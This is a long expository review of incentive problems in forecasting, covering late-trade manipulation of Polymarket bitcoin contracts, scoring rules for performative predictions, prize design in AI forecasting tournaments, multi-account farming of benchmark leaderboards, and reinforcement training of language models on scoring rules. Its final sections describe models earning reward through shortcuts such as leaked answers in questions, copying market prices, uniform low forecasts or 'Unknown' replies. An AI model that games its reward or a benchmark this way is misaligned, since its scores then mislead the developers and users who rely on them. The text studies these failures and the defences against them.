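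Order flow increased much more when it could affect the result. In the roughly 6 percent of cycles where the contract stood between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, the increase was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. The bitcoin price then reversed about a quarter of its final movement within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the other cycles. This reversal did not occur before the launch. News about bitcoin would normally have a lasting effect on the price, so the reversal suggests that many of these trades did not reflect news.

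To find individual pushes, the researchers divided the net order flow in each cycle's last ten seconds by the typical ten-second amount earlier in that cycle. They flagged the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 cycles, in which the final flow was at least 16 times the typical amount. This measure uses neither the contract's price nor its result. The table compares the percentage of cycles that the less likely side won when a flagged push favored that side with the percentage it won in unflagged cycles. The last two columns cover the period after Polymarket began using an average price.

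| Price of the favorite | Single reading: no flag | Single reading: push for the underdog | 60-second average: no flag | 60-second average: push for the underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41.4 | 65.4 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| 60–70 cents | 29.1 | 68.3 | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| 70–80 cents | 17.7 | 54.3 | 24.4 | 22.5 |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7 | 54.4 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0 | 34.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

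When the favorite cost at least 90 cents, a push for the other side succeeded about a third of the time. Late trading could therefore decide the result, but this success rate doesn't show why people traded, because a burst of buying after real news would also raise the bitcoin price and help the up side win. The evidence of a motive comes from the reversals and the concentration of order flow in undecided cycles.

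### Who gained, and why hedging does not fit

The blockchain records every wallet's profit. Dai and colleagues labeled a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five flagged cycles and made at least $2,000 from them in total. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this test.

| Group | Wallets | Profit in flagged cycles | Profit in other cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
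| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The researchers chose only wallets that had made money in flagged cycles, so the total for the 821 wallets had to be positive. That selection rule alone guarantees about $1.6 million. Some of these traders may have been lucky, and lucky traders would also break even in the other cycles. Choosing wallets by their profits in one month and measuring their profits in the next would give a cleaner estimate.

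The scheme could plausibly have been profitable. If a trader buys N shares at price c and a push gives them a probability p of winning, they profit on average when N(p − c) is more than they lose on the bitcoin trades. In cycles with an upward push, the labeled manipulators together held about 8,800 more up shares than down shares at the close. If they had paid 10 cents for each and won 34 percent of the time, their expected gain would have been about $2,100 before the cost of the push. Net buying on Binance in the final ten seconds was about $1.7 million, so they could have afforded to lose 12 cents on every $100 of bitcoin they bought.

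Late bitcoin trades can have an innocent explanation. A market maker that has sold "up" shares loses money if bitcoin rises, and can protect itself by buying bitcoin. This hedging could push the price above the level at which the shares pay out, without anyone intending it.

The trades seem too large to be hedges. In the cycles with an upward push, Polymarket's market makers together were short about 1,350 up shares as the last ten seconds began. They could lose at most about $1,400 on those shares, and nobody would spend $1.7 million on bitcoin to protect against that. The timing doesn't fit hedging either, because the market makers' exposure grew steadily through the cycle, while net buying of bitcoin stayed close to zero until the final minute or so. And once the favorite costs more than 90 cents, a small change in bitcoin's price barely affects the value of a share, which leaves little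 to hedge, yet pushes still overturned a third of those cycles.

### What happened when Polymarket used an average

On August 7, 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study, Polymarket began to settle these contracts on an average price. From August 14 the average covered 60 seconds, so pushing the price during the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before.

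The change reduced the reward for pushing the price without giving anyone new evidence about bitcoin. In the 79 days before it, the late rise in order flow was still 3.3 times as large in undecided cycles as in the others. In the 79 days from August 14, the difference disappeared. The comparison is not perfect, because after the change the researchers had to identify undecided cycles 60 seconds before the close instead of 10, but it is better evidence of motive than the profits are.

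The researchers also applied their profit test to the 79 days before the change and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in flagged cycles. After the change, the same wallets made about $8,000 in such cycles. Part of that fall could be because some of the wallets had simply been lucky before the change. The researchers found little sign that traders had switched to pushing throughout the 60 seconds.

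A longer contract also seems to help, because ordinary trading has more time to move the price away from the threshold. Before August, Polymarket's 15-minute contract settled on the same kind of single reading, and late order flow rose by only about 7 percent at settlement.

The traders behind these pushes bet sincerely. A trader who buys the underdog at 10 cents, planning a push that works a third of the time, believes the shares are worth more than 10 cents, and payment for accuracy rewards that belief. But the belief is about the trader's own plan, so other people can't learn from it where bitcoin would otherwise have gone.

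The pushes can also hurt people who never trade with a manipulator. In Dai and colleagues' model, bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may be a push, so they raise the price less when one arrives. Late purchases by people with real information therefore move the price too little. In one example, someone who pays 50 cents for an up share wins only 47 percent of the time.

### Paying for forecasts that change events

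Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't influence the event. Many useful forecasts break this assumption without any manipulation, because people act on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which no forecast can be right. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid infections is above 0.5. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always occur. A forecast of 0.9 then leads to distancing and few infections, while a forecast of 0.2 leads to no distancing and many infections.

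The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate probability for each decision the government could make. The probability of many infections is 1 without distancing and 0 with it, and both forecasts are correct whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision.

Even when a correct answer exists, a forecaster may not want to give it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a sponsor has two options, A with a 0.5 chance of success and B with a 0.25 chance. The sponsor chooses the option with the higher forecast and applies the Brier score, a squared-error penalty, to that forecast. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and 0.25, so the sponsor chooses A and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for A instead, the sponsor chooses B and the expected penalty falls to about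 0.19. Because the sponsor never tries A, nobody finds out that the forecast for it was wrong.

The earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty relies on the report being unable to change p(1 − p), one part of the expected penalty. Here the report determines which option the sponsor tries, so the forecaster can reduce that part by steering the sponsor toward an option that is easier to predict.

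Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules such as the Brier score can't, in general, guarantee honest forecasts when a sponsor uses the forecasts to choose between options. For example, if the sponsor chooses the hard-to-predict option whenever the forecasts are accurate and the easy one whenever they are slightly off, the forecaster scores better by being slightly off, even about the option the sponsor chooses. A rule that guarantees honesty has to use more information or rely on stronger assumptions about how the sponsor decides.

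One solution is to give the forecaster a stake in the sponsor's success. In the example, the sponsor could pay 1 for a success plus 0.2 × (1 − squared error). The accuracy part adds at most 0.2, while choosing B instead of A lowers the success payment by 0.25 on average, so the forecaster loses money on average by steering the choice to B. To set the 0.2, the sponsor must know that the options' chances of success differ by more than that.

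Chen and colleagues proposed another solution in 2011, in which the sponsor chooses at random and divides the score by the probability of the option chosen. If the sponsor chooses A nine times in ten, it divides a score for A by 0.9 and a score for B by 0.1. On average the forecaster then receives the full score for both options, whatever the sponsor prefers.

If the same decision comes up many times, the sponsor can also estimate how hard each option was to predict and correct for it. Suppose it tries an option n times and a fraction f of the tries succeed. For a forecast r, the penalty is

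(f − r)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term removes the effect of chance, so on average the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The sponsor needs at least two outcomes for each option it scores.

| Rule | Honest report: A 0.5, B 0.25 | Misleading report: A 0.2, B 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − squared error | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Success + 0.2 × (1 − squared error) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
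| (1 − squared error) ÷ probability of the choice | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Penalty corrected for difficulty | 0 | 0 |

The second rule leads the sponsor to the better option and gives it an accurate forecast for that option. But it doesn't check the forecast for B, so a forecaster who reports 0.1 for B earns just as much. The third rule checks both forecasts, but the sponsor must sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse. If it does so one time in a hundred, it has to multiply the score by 100 when that happens, which makes the pay very uneven. The last rule removes the gain from steering but gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the honest report.

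None of these rules would have stopped the bitcoin traders. They could move the price themselves, so they did not need a sponsor to act on their forecast. A forecaster who reports a probability of 0.34 and then acts to make the true probability 0.34 has given a correct forecast, and even the penalty corrected for difficulty would average zero.

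## Prizes in forecasting tournaments and benchmarks for AI

A forecasting tournament scores participants on the same questions and gives prizes to those who score best. The scoring rule is usually proper, which means that participants get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. But to win a prize, a participant has to outscore the others, and reporting something other than what they believe can improve their chances.

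### One prize and a hundred bots

Suppose 100 bots all believe that an event has a probability of 0.9, and one prize goes to the bot with the best Brier score. If they all report 0.9, they tie, and each has a 1 percent chance of the prize. If one reports 0.91 instead, it wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 90 percent of the time. Its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001.

The other bots can work this out too, so the reports climb toward 1. Once every bot reports 1, they tie again, and a bot that switches to anything lower wins outright if the event doesn't happen. That gives it a 10 percent chance of winning instead of 1 percent. With n bots, breaking away from a unanimous 1 improves a bot's chance of winning if the probability that the event doesn't happen is greater than 1/n, which here requires more than ten bots.

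The reports reach an equilibrium when 90 bots report 1 and 10 report 0. Each bot then has a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. Switching sides would slightly lower that chance, and a report in between would never win. The sponsor could still recover the bots' shared belief of 0.9 by averaging the reports, although no bot reported it. Real bots have different beliefs, and a sponsor who sees a report of 1 can't tell whether the bot is certain or exaggerating to win the prize.

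According to Sempere and Lawsen, Lichtendahl and Winkler proved in 2007 that, with two forecasters, aiming for the top of a leaderboard creates different incentives from maximizing a score.

### How the effect shrinks with more questions

Adding questions doesn't reduce the incentive to exaggerate if the bots are identical. A bot that reports 0.91 on one question and matches the others on the rest still wins 90 percent of the time. Real bots disagree, so their total scores are spread out and a small exaggeration on one question seldom decides the winner. Skill also counts for more in a long contest. With four times as many questions, a better forecaster's expected lead is four times as large, but the typical effect of luck only doubles.

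Sempere and Lawsen simulated short tournaments in which participants gave a probability distribution for an unknown number. One forecaster knew the true distributions and competed against 30 others over five questions. With honest reports, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time, not much better than the 9.7 percent expected by chance. Distorting one report raised this to 16.2 percent, and distorting two raised it to 17.3 percent. With about ten questions, distorting a single report helped much less.

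The problem can last longer in a large field. In a simulation with 100 participants and 30 questions, the forecaster who knew the truth reached the top five about 10 percent of the time. Some forecasters whose distributions were slightly off reached it about 15 percent of the time, including both deliberate exaggerators and forecasters who were just inaccurate. A prize for the top few therefore rewards unusual reports, whether deliberate or mistaken.

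### Other problems with tournament scores

Sempere and Lawsen also found incentives, unrelated to rank, to misreport or withhold forecasts. One is an incentive to avoid hard questions. If a question's true probability is p, an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is above 0.16 when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. A forecaster with an average penalty of 0.16 should therefore expect to make it worse by answering any question in that range, even if they know the probability exactly.

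Another problem affected the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, which averaged the penalty over the time that a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves to no. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole record. If not, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports r for two weeks and 0 after that expects a penalty of

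0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest at r = 0.74. Someone who believes 10 percent therefore does best by reporting 74 percent. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this by counting a score of zero for the days between an early result and the planned closing date.

On the forecasting site CSET-Foretell, a participant in the top 1 percent pointed out that they would earn many points if a question resolved yes, and that it could resolve no only in about five years. The participant added, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

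Competition also discourages people from sharing evidence. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they now commented less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

### Drawing lots for the prize

Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing prizes for rank with a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets. The right number of tickets makes honesty the best policy. Let S be a bot's score, defined as 1 minus its Brier penalty, let A be the average score of the other bots, and let n be the number of bots. The sponsor gives each bot a chance of winning equal to

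(1 + S − A) / n.

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A bot can't change the other bots' scores, and its chance of winning rises linearly with its own score, so it should report whatever maximizes its expected score. In the example with 100 bots, moving its forecast from 0.9 to 0.91 now lowers a bot's chance of winning by one in a million. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) studies contests that reward honesty.

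The drawback is that luck plays a much larger part. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tested five language models and a random-answer program on about 350 Polymarket questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a Brier penalty of 0.1945, compared with 0.3384 for the random program. If a sponsor had drawn lots for one prize with odds based on these averages, Claude would have had a 17.2 percent chance of winning and the random program 14.3 percent.

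The sponsor could instead hold a draw for every question and give the prize to the bot that wins the most draws. Winning a draw never hurts a bot's chances, so honest forecasting is still the best strategy as long as the questions are unrelated. But after 350 draws, the random program would be ahead of Claude about one time in six. It would almost never be ahead if the bots were ranked by average score.

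A steeper lottery would favor skill more, but Sempere and Lawsen note that the original problem returns if the lottery rewards beating the crowd too heavily. If it is too flat, forecasters have little reason to work hard.

### How Metaculus pays bots

Metaculus runs a $50,000 tournament for bots three times a year, with 300 to 500 questions each time, and a $1,000 contest every two weeks, with about 60 questions (Metaculus, 2026). Its standard rule divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each participant's total Peer score, rather than by lottery, and participants with negative totals get nothing. The Peer score is 100 times the difference between a participant's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's.

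Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that dividing the prize pool in proportion to forecasters' total scores would have spread the money too thinly, so the new rule uses the squares of those totals. In past tournaments, it would have given the best forecaster 21 percent of the pool on average, compared with 41 percent under the previous rule.

Squaring gives participants some reason to gamble, because the average of a squared total is the square of the average plus the variance. This incentive weakens as the total grows. Suppose a bot believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and everyone else reports 0.5. The table shows the report that maximizes the bot's expected squared total, assuming the bot's share of the pool is small.

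| Points from other questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999, the highest Metaculus allows |
| 1,000 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 | 0.704 |

Metaculus reports that GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 tournament with 5,442 points over 288 questions. A bot like that has almost nothing to gain from exaggerating. In a 60-question contest, a strong bot might score 1,000 points and gain slightly by overstating its beliefs by a couple of percentage points. Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, which seems fair for the main tournament.

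The squared rule also suits contests where the leaders are hard to tell apart. GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 points a question and the runner-up 18.3, with margins of error of about 4 and 5 points. Luck would largely have decided who won a single prize. Under the squared rule, the winner's share is about 6 percent larger than the runner-up's.

Duplicate entries would pay well if Metaculus allowed them. Suppose the owner of a good bot in a field of 100 enters ten copies instead of one. Each copy's Peer score falls by about 8 percent, because Metaculus now also compares the copies with each other. But when each copy's total is squared and the results are added together, the sum is more than eight times the single bot's squared total.

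Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows each user only one prize-eligible bot. Bot makers must also let Metaculus inspect their code, and they may not adjust individual forecasts by hand. The general rules from Metaculus (2025) are stricter, since anyone who enters a competition more than once, including under another email address or identity, forfeits all their entries. These rules depend on Metaculus knowing who owns each account. Code inspection may help, but identical code doesn't prove common ownership, because Metaculus gives all newcomers the same templates.

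### Copying the crowd

The average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, so a bot can do well by copying it. Metaculus reports that its own crowd forecast would have come second in the bot tournament for the last quarter of 2024. The bot that did come second won $4,477. On the 350 Polymarket questions, an agent that repeated the market price would have had a Brier penalty of 0.1995, better than two of the five language models.

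The rules of the first bot tournament, in 2024, explicitly let bots use public forecasts from other platforms, according to Metaculus. A copied forecast may be sincere, but the sponsor gets no new information for the prize money.

Metaculus mainly deals with this by hiding forecasts. It often hides the crowd forecast when a question opens, and in the spring 2026 tournament it hid its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots. It also favors questions that don't appear elsewhere, according to its *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*. These measures don't work for a benchmark built on public markets, since anyone can look up the price.

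### Scoring against the market price

Foresight Arena, the benchmark that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov created, measures how much an agent improves on the market price. Each round has about seven Polymarket questions. Before the deadline, every agent submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts, which fixes them without showing them to the others, and it reveals the forecasts later. The benchmark also records the market's midpoint price at the deadline. If b is that price, r is the agent's report and x is the outcome (1 or 0), the agent's Alpha Score is

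(b − x)² − (r − x)².

An agent that copies the price gets exactly zero, whatever happens. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

(b − p)² − (r − p)².

The agent's reported probability affects only the second term, so the score is strictly proper, like the Brier score. Suppose the price is 0.6 and the agent correctly believes the probability is 0.8. If it reports 0.8, it scores 0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.04.

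Telling such an edge from luck takes many questions. The standard deviation of the score on one question is 2|b − r|√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.15 when the event has even odds and the agent differs from the market by 15 percentage points. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that, at that standard deviation, a benchmark needs about 350 predictions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02, and about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01.

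Their results from January to April 2026 cover about 350 predictions per model. The last column is a rough estimate, based on the standard errors, of how far each model's forecasts were from the market price.

| Model | Average Alpha | Standard error | Distance from price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.0049 | 0.0036 | 8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.0041 | 0.0037 | 8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.0034 | 0.0035 | 7 points |
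| Grok 4.1 | −0.0015 | 0.0017 | 4 points |
| GLM 4.7 | −0.0077 | 0.0038 | 8 points |

None of the three positive scores is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the models' predictions stayed closer to the price than the 15 points assumed in the calculation, so their scores are less noisy. If Claude's true edge is 0.0049, about 1,150 predictions should be enough to confirm it, compared with about 5,800 under the original assumption.

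Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that Grok and GLM did worse because they followed the market price and added noise. That explanation fits Grok, which stayed close to the price and scored close to zero. But GLM seems to have strayed from the price about as far as Claude did, so it probably did worse because it departed from the price in the wrong cases.

To get clearer results sooner, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose scoring only the questions on which an agent differs meaningfully from the crowd. This would create a new reason to exaggerate. Suppose the benchmark counts a forecast only if it is at least 0.10 from the price. If the price is 0.60 and an agent believes the probability is 0.66, it gets nothing for reporting honestly. If it reports 0.70, its expected score is 0.06² − 0.04² = 0.002.

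### What free entries can still farm

An operator with enough accounts can get a perfect score in a short contest without knowing anything about the questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so if the operator enters 1,024 bots, each with a different set, one of them is certain to get every answer right.

Nobody could cover 350 questions this way, but a leaderboard can still reward an operator for submitting many entries. Although Foresight Arena accepts only one set of forecasts per address in each round, anyone can create more addresses, and the platform pays the transaction costs. An operator can have good reasons to run several agents. For example, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, entered five versions of their own agent to compare designs.

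Suppose an operator with no information runs 100 accounts. On each question, every account submits the market price moved 6 points up or down at random. If the market prices are right on average, each account has an expected Alpha of −0.0036. But after 350 questions, the luckiest of the 100 will typically have about +0.0036, slightly better than Gemini. With 1,000 accounts and moves of about 8 points, the luckiest will typically have about +0.006, ahead of all five models.

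Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect developers to use these records to sell their agents, and they say nobody can alter the records or report them selectively. It may be impossible to alter any one account's record, but an operator with 1,000 accounts can still report selectively by showing a buyer only the best one. The buyer can guard against this by asking the operator to name an account and then counting only later rounds, in which a lucky account should fall back below zero. Requiring a deposit for each account, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list as a possible addition, would also help.

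An operator could also commit to forecasts and then withhold any that later news made look wrong, so a trustworthy record has to count the forecasts that were never revealed.

Metaculus addresses the problem of multiple accounts more directly by limiting each user to one bot. But it also gives entrants model credits donated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which an operator could farm by applying under several names and spending the credits on other work. AskNews, which supplies free news searches, asks bot makers for their full name and a LinkedIn or similar profile when they renew their access.

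If a sponsor paid cash for positive Alpha Scores and charged for negative ones, running many uninformed accounts would lose money on average. The operator would profit only if they could keep the rewards from winning accounts and abandon the losing accounts without paying what they owed.

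## Language models trained on a scoring rule

Developers also use scoring rules to train forecasting models. The reward is then a number that a program uses to adjust the model, rather than money. A model in training can't use several tricks that work in tournaments, such as opening a second account or abandoning a losing one. But training reinforces whatever scores well, including some answers that do so for reasons that have little to do with forecasting.

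### One training step

The method needs questions whose answers the trainer knows and the model doesn't. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 such questions from news articles. For each question, they used only news published by a set date and asked whether some event would happen later. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked out the answer from later news. They trained Qwen3-32B, and every event resolved after that model's knowledge cutoff.

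Training repeats four steps for each question:

1. The model reads the news up to the cutoff and answers several times, here four. It picks its words partly at random, so the lines of reasoning differ and so do the probabilities.
2. The program scores each probability against the outcome.
3. It subtracts the group's average score from each score. The difference is called the advantage.
4. It adjusts the model to make every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

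Researchers call this group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Suppose the four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reward is minus the squared error.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average if the true probability is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
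| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

On any one question, the program most strengthens an extreme answer, either 0.9 or 0.6. It strengthens the honest answer, 0.7, the most only when the effects are added up over many similar questions.

This makes learning slow and uneven. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, simulated the problem with arithmetic questions. If the right answer was 60, the program scored the model against 100 with 60 percent probability and against 0 otherwise. The model ended up closer to one trained on the true answers in one run, and closer to one rewarded only for correct formatting in another.

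Levy's remedy was to train on the current market price instead of the outcome. A very small model trained this way on 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions matched the prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. However, a model that learned to do this perfectly would only repeat the price. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that using prices reduces variance but adds bias, because prices can reflect herding and thin trading.

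Training on outcomes can still work well. On 293 Metaculus questions, the *Future-as-Label* model's Brier penalty fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The starting score was poor, though, since a program that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

### Five rules with the same best answer

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues used the same method to compare five strictly proper rules. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, once under each rule and kept everything else the same. Each run had 200 steps of 32 questions, slightly less than one pass through the 7,076 training questions, with eight forecasts per question.

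Three of the rules were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the reported probability. The other two rules come from a family that weights errors by where they fall on the probability scale. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 0.5.

The researchers tested the models on 965 other questions, of which 28.5 percent resolved yes. Calibration error is the average gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between the forecast probability and how often the events happened. Discrimination is the chance that a model gave a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. The token count is the average number of word fragments in an answer.

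| Training reward | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Training changed how the models used the probability scale more than it improved their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error fell by about half or more under four of the rules, while discrimination rose by 0.026 at most. The trained models also gave many more low probabilities than the original model did.

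A statistical breakdown of the Brier penalty supports the same conclusion. It attributes each improvement to less systematic bias, less random noise or more information about the outcome. For the model trained on the logarithmic rule, lower bias reduced the original penalty by 6.1 percent, lower noise by 2.6 percent and better information by 1.3 percent. For the model trained on the Brier rule, the figures were 5.8, 0.4 and 3.7 percent. Both models therefore gained most from correcting a systematic bias, probably a tendency to expect too many events to happen. The log-trained model gave steadier answers than the Brier-trained model but drew less information from the news.

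The small differences in the table could be luck, since each row comes from one training run. The researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds each. The two groups had identical average discrimination, and the log-trained models had a slightly lower Brier penalty than the Brier-trained ones. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, and the difference in information and noise remained.

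### Why the rules produce different forecasters

Suppose the evidence supports a probability p and the model reports r. Under any of these rules, the expected score changes with r at the rate

w(r) × (p − r),

where w(r) is a positive weight that depends on the rule. It is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(r(1 − r)) for the logarithmic score. The rate is zero only when r = p, so every rule has the same best answer. But the weight determines how hard each training step pulls a wrong forecast toward that answer. The table shows the pull on two forecasts that are both 0.10 too high.

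| Rule | Reports 0.15, should be 0.05 | Reports 0.60, should be 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.003 | 0.24 |

Beta(8,8) barely changes low forecasts in 200 steps, though with unlimited training even a weak training signal would eventually correct them. Low forecasts are common when most events don't happen, so this probably explains why the trained model's calibration error stayed close to the untrained model's.

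More training might not fully remove the differences. One model produces all the forecasts, so an adjustment that improves its forecasts on one kind of question can worsen them on another. The weight on each kind of question determines which errors remain.

A drawback of the logarithmic score is that it occasionally gives a very large penalty, which makes individual training steps noisier. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the forecasting company Mantic got more stable training from the Brier score, and suggests that this is because Brier scores have a limited range.

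### Missing evidence and misused evidence

These models received a fixed packet of news. An agent that does its own research can fail by not finding the evidence or by reporting something the evidence doesn't support. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures mathematically.

Let q be the probability supported by all the news available on the forecast date, h the probability supported by what the agent found, and r its report. The distance between q and h is the information gap, and the distance between h and r is the reporting gap. Under the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, the average penalty exceeds the best possible one by

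average of (q − h)² + average of (h − r)².

For example, an agent finds articles that support a probability of 0.6. The full archive would support 0.8 half the time and 0.4 the other half. If the agent reports 0.7, the information gap adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected loss and the reporting gap adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.05. A direct calculation gives the same total, because the report differs from the full-archive probability by 0.1 half the time and by 0.3 the other half, and the average of 0.01 and 0.09 is 0.05.

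Ye and colleagues trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search a dated news archive, read articles, run calculations and report probabilities. The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them with more than two possible outcomes, and the model forecast each event on several dates. On 230 later events, its Brier penalty fell from 0.731 before training to 0.626 after. This version of the penalty adds up the errors over all the options and runs from 0 to 2. Spreading probability equally over the options gives 0.771.

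To find out where the gain came from, the researchers saved the articles that the original and trained agents had collected. They then asked four models to forecast from each collection without doing their own research.

| Model reading the articles | Original agent's articles | Trained agent's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
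| Original GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

The trained agent's articles helped every reader, including two not involved in the training, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained reader beat the original by about 0.06 on the same articles, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from reporting. More than half of that advantage, 0.035, remained without articles, so much of what the model learned was a better default for questions it knew little about.

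A reporting gap is not evidence of insincerity, because the formula compares the report with what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the articles. An agent that misreads the articles and honestly states its conclusion also has a gap. GPT-5.6 Terra's lower penalty on the same articles suggests the trained model still had such a gap, although GPT-5.6 Terra may have had more recent background knowledge.

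Training can also widen one gap while narrowing the other. Following an earlier method, Ye and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on fixed packets of news, and this training never rewarded research. When they then gave this copy search tools, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

### Answers hidden in the training data

A model can collect full reward by finding the answer instead of forecasting it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) had a language model write questions from news articles and found that over 40 percent of the selected questions contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the text. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90 percent of the questions that contained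 the answer, and a text search caught the rest. Training on the cleaned questions improved the forecasts.

Answers can also leak through the choice of questions, which is harder to see. Suppose a trainer in June collects only questions that have already resolved. A question about whether something will happen by December will be included only if the event has already happened or can no longer happen. The model could learn that distant deadlines mean yes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, kept such questions out of their test set by including only questions originally due to close by the time they built the set. They also showed the model each training question only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the result.

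*FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on questions that are still open, so the outcome can't leak, but the trainer has to wait for each result. *TEMPO* (2026) checks the date of each piece of evidence in an answer and penalizes the model for using anything from after the cutoff.

Like a leak, the market price offers a model a shortcut. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, training reduced the Brier penalty from 0.215 to 0.190, while the Polymarket price at the same moment scored 0.151. A model that could see the price would have improved more by copying it than this model did through training. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) therefore hides the tools for looking up prices during training, so the model can earn reward only from its research and prior knowledge.

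### Safe answers

If most events in a dataset don't happen, a model can score fairly well by giving the same low probability every time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage this under some training setups. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five scoring rules, a constant answer of 0.285 would have had a Brier penalty of 0.204. The untrained model's penalty was 0.018 lower than that and the Brier-trained model's was 0.039 lower, so training did more than teach the base rate.

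Mantic's results pass a similar check. Training raised its model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, while a constant forecast of 18.8 percent would have scored 22.3. In the best mix of five forecasts from different models, two came from the trained model, which suggests that it contributed information the others lacked, something a constant forecast could not have done.

Open-ended questions allow an even safer answer, "Unknown" with zero confidence. Chandak and colleagues asked their model to name an outcome, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and state its confidence c. Their version of the Brier score gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. An honest guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, while "Unknown" earns 0. The model had almost nothing to gain from such a guess, and it answered "Unknown"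 with near-zero confidence in about 40 percent of samples.

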